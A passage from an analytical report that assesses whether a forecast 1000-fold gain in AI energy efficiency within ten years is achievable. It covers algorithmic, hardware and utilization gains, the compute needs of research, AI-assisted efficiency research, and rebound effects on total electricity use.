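| 3× | Published language models, rounded (Ho and colleagues) | 6.3 | 4.8 | 1.7 million× |

On these figures, a 1000-fold gain in ten years looks easy, since all but the lowest rate would produce it. The five-year forecast is harder to meet. If algorithms and data improve efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, the combined gain after five years would be about 50-fold, half of what Chen and colleagues predict with high confidence.

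### Savings in training compute

All four rates describe training compute, while the target concerns energy and includes inference. Gains in training and inference can differ widely. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold reduction in training compute, but only about a 1.7-fold reduction in arithmetic per answer.

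According to a table of published estimates from Epoch AI, the first reasoning models improved training efficiency roughly tenfold on science and mathematics tests. They did this by writing much longer answers, so each answer used more energy. FlashAttention, by contrast, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. The table above could therefore overstate or understate the energy savings.

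The price of running open-weight models has fallen threefold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This is better evidence about inference, although it comes from less than two years of prices. The fall would have to continue for about five more years, alongside better chips, to reach a 1000-fold gain.

### Overlapping gains

Multiplying separately measured gains can overstate the total, as it did in the experiments of Patel and Han and of Gundlach and colleagues. In both cases, the combined gain was about 70% of what the separate gains implied, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the factors of 10, 20 and 5 overlapped to the same degree, they would give a total gain of 100- to 140-fold instead of 1000-fold.

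That calculation probably exaggerates the problem. A more efficient chip and a smaller model interfere with each other less than two changes to the same small network do. The problem is greatest where the hardware and algorithmic estimates both include the same improvement, as with low-precision arithmetic.

### Gains that depended on growing compute

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 2.1-fold rate for training runs that grew about fourfold a year, and most of the gain came from methods that save more compute at larger scales. The rate is relative to an LSTM. If the baseline is instead a 2026 model, running 2026 methods on more chips contributes nothing to the 1000-fold gain, and the whole algorithmic share must come from new methods or better data.

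It is uncertain how much slower progress would be if training compute stayed constant, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that it might be half as fast. Halving the rate on a logarithmic scale reduces annual gains of 3-fold and 2.1-fold to 1.73-fold and 1.45-fold. If chips also improve 1.4-fold a year, a 1000-fold gain then takes 7.8 or 9.8 years, which still just meets the deadline. The methods that Gundlach and colleagues treat as equally useful at every scale contributed a 2.6-fold gain in eleven years, or 1.09-fold a year. If only those methods are counted, the target takes 16 years, even with the gains from chips.

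Some gains may shrink with scale. Patel and Han suspect that their gain from better data does, and Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms cite research in which filtering helped models trained with little compute but hurt those trained with a lot. This makes the row for 1.57 a year less certain.

### Small models

Chen and colleagues expect most AI work to move from data centres to specialized models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, running on cars, robots and consumer devices. At the small scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 20-fold in 11 years, or 1.31-fold a year. At that rate, a 1000-fold gain would take 11 years even with better chips.

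But the slower rate applies to networks with a few million parameters, and the models that Chen and colleagues have in mind are much larger. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes more than a million times as much compute as training one of those networks.

Other evidence suggests that models of a practical size have become much more efficient. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) splits the rise in scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, into the effects of more compute, progress shared by all developers and methods particular to one company. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much training compute, the increase in compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. Among smaller models, shared progress and company methods contributed about equally, and together they allowed models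 to become much smaller while performing almost as well. A target that holds ability fixed depends on these gains in efficiency.

Chen and colleagues think models 10 to 100 times smaller could match today's large ones, but only in selected fields. A small model that designs circuits as well as a large one cannot necessarily replace it for other work. Whether specialization counts towards the tenfold gain from algorithms therefore depends on which tasks the baseline includes, and Chen and colleagues do not specify them.

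### The fivefold gain from systems

Chen and colleagues describe the 20-fold factor as "silicon utilization and advances", but better utilization is also the most obvious way to make systems more efficient, so they may be counting some of it twice. The trend in speed per watt would supply a 20-fold gain in about nine years without better utilization, so all of the improvement in utilization can be counted toward system efficiency instead.

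They report that deployed systems often run at 5–20% utilization and set a goal of at least 60%. Reaching 60% would be a threefold gain from 20% and a twelvefold gain from 5%. A fivefold gain implies a starting point of 12%, near the middle of their range. The energy saving would be somewhat smaller, since idle chips draw less power than busy ones.

Large training runs start from a much higher level. A commenter's reply to Byrnes, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists published figures:

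| Training run | Utilization |
|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019, one GPU | 30% |
| PaLM, 2022, about 6,000 chips | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 2024, 16,000 GPUs | 38–43% |
| MegaScale, 2024, about 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4, 2025, 32,000 GPUs | 39% |

Going from the figures since 2022 to 60% would be only a 1.1- to 1.6-fold gain. Like Byrnes, the commenter thinks most optimization work at this scale only offsets the extra communication in larger clusters.

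Cutting the energy used outside the GPUs is another possible saving. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs account for about 40% of the power in frontier AI data centres. Eliminating the rest would cut energy use 2.5-fold, but this is an unreachable upper limit because GPUs need cooling, networks and other processors. Even at that limit, a training run at 38% utilization could gain only about fourfold, while an inference system at 20% could gain 7.5-fold. The fivefold factor is therefore plausible for inference systems with low utilization but not for large training runs, although the 1000-fold target covers both.

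A more cautious estimate would be a threefold gain from systems in inference and a 1.5-fold gain in training. If chips improve on trend, algorithms and data would have to supply about 12-fold in inference and 23-fold in training over ten years, or 1.28-fold and 1.37-fold a year. Both rates are below the 1.57-fold a year that Patel and Han found for recipes and data together, but the gap is small enough that overlapping gains and slower growth in compute can't be ignored.

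### How much compute research needs

Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to new methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 innovations in the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments in the original publication and recorded the total speed of the hardware.

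The experiments behind these innovations used modest amounts of compute. Those for the original transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs, and those for FlashAttention took 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers only had to check that the programs ran faster. Some of these nine still needed many chips. For example, ZeRO, which divides a model's training data structures among GPUs, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Limiting experiments to eight H100s, or to the compute used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations.

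The compute requirements are rising, however. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold, while performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. If these trends continue until 2028, a typical innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. At 40% utilization and $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $2 million, which is little for a leading company but a lot for a university group.

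Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the papers that introduced each method. This leaves out failed ideas, later tests on larger models, and the work of companies that publish little, which together could be most of the total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Confirming that a method works may therefore take much more compute than discovering it.

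Conversely, a method may help only large models. It would look useless in a small experiment, so a researcher with few chips would discard it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could hold back the discovery of methods as well as their use. Forethought adds that recognizing a good method takes less judgement in larger experiments, because its advantage becomes obvious. For example, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale.

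### Can more researchers replace more chips?

If compute limits research, hiring more people or using AI systems as researchers will help less. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily one can replace the other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and fitted

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

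Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how strongly companies shift from staff to compute as compute becomes relatively cheaper. Staff and compute are good substitutes if σ is above 1, while each is of little use without the other if σ is near 0.

The equation gave σ = 2.58, so compute and researchers appeared to be good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its leading models. These experiments take more compute as the models grow. This version gave σ = −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ near zero would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

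Neither result is strong evidence. Each rests on only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption determines the number of large experiments, which the second version depends on. They acknowledge that its estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Tadepalli's model of self-improving AI also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which Tadepalli notes could be a bottleneck.

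Cunningham and colleagues offer a simpler way to relate research to progress. If both grow steadily,

return to research = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort)

Growth in research effort is the average of growth in staff, experimental compute and AI use, weighted by spending. Staff at leading companies recently grew two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, so the return on research effort is probably around 1, with wide uncertainty. At a return of 1, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes a tenfold increase in research effort. Over ten years, effort would have to grow 26% a year, far below its recent rate. The roadmap's algorithmic factor therefore looks affordable even if research budgets grow much more slowly than they have. The return could fall, however, as the easier improvements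 run out.

### AI systems as efficiency researchers

AI systems could supply some of the extra research effort. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. AI also discovered the 2026 algorithms for 3SUM and k-SAT, which experts had missed, but these algorithms do not make language models cheaper to run.

Researchers have also applied AI to the development of language models. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) presents *DataEvolve*, in which an AI system develops its own methods for selecting pre-training text. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) has a model use the results of earlier experiments to predict how much a proposed change will help before anyone tests it. Good predictions would let researchers skip unpromising runs, which is one way thinking could replace compute.

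Better training data may suit this approach especially well. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that AI researchers could find many such improvements simply by training models on different data and comparing the results. But past improvements mostly brought the average text closer to the best that people had already written. Forethought expects progress to slow but not stop once data reach that level, because AI would then have to create better examples than any that exist.

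AI may also make its largest contributions where little room is left. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most with improvements that are cheap to check, such as faster programs, which have a ceiling, and less with new architectures. They illustrate the effect on the whole system with

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of two procedures that both have to run. Suppose each takes half the compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total compute then falls only by about half, and further work on the same procedure gains almost nothing.

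Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI progress could speed itself up with no growth in staff or chips. In their model, this requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate about 9% since coding agents appeared, and say the figure has been rising. The calculation is rough. A 1000-fold gain in ten years requires a steady rate of progress, not a self-accelerating one, so AI would help even if it only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

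### Why total energy use could still rise

A 1000-fold gain in efficiency would not necessarily reduce the electricity AI uses. As AI becomes cheaper, people use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. If energy and price per answer both fall by a factor g, and each 1% fall in price raises use by about ε%, total energy changes by a factor of

g^(ε − 1)

For a 1000-fold gain, total energy falls to a quarter if ε is 0.8 and quadruples if it is 1.2. Recent growth in use does not show which value is closer to the truth, because use also rises when models become more capable and when investors pay for new data centres.

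So far, computing power has grown faster than efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year. Because speed per watt rises only 1.4-fold a year, the power those new chips need grows about 1.8-fold a year. AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. The power capacity of the largest one on record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A single chatbot query, by contrast, uses less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds.

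Training compute has grown even faster, at fivefold a year. If it continued at that pace for ten years, the largest training run would use about 98,000 times as much energy as today, even with the 100-fold gain that Chen and colleagues expect from silicon and systems. Better algorithms would make the resulting model more capable but would not reduce that energy use. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would use about 350 gigawatt-hours on the example chip used earlier. Multiplied by 98,000, that is roughly the world's annual electricity consumption, so training compute cannot keep growing fivefold a year for a decade. With the same 100-fold gain, training compute could grow only 1.6-fold a year if the energy used by the largest run were to stay constant.

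Chen and colleagues expect better chips and algorithms to create demand by making possible applications that are too expensive today, such as robots that run AI continuously. They also predict a power shortage in the United States within five years. If electricity supply limits how much computation AI companies can run, the companies are likely to use any efficiency gain to run more. A 1000-fold gain would then let them do up to 1000 times as much useful work with the same electricity, and total consumption would fall only if demand grew less than 1000-fold.
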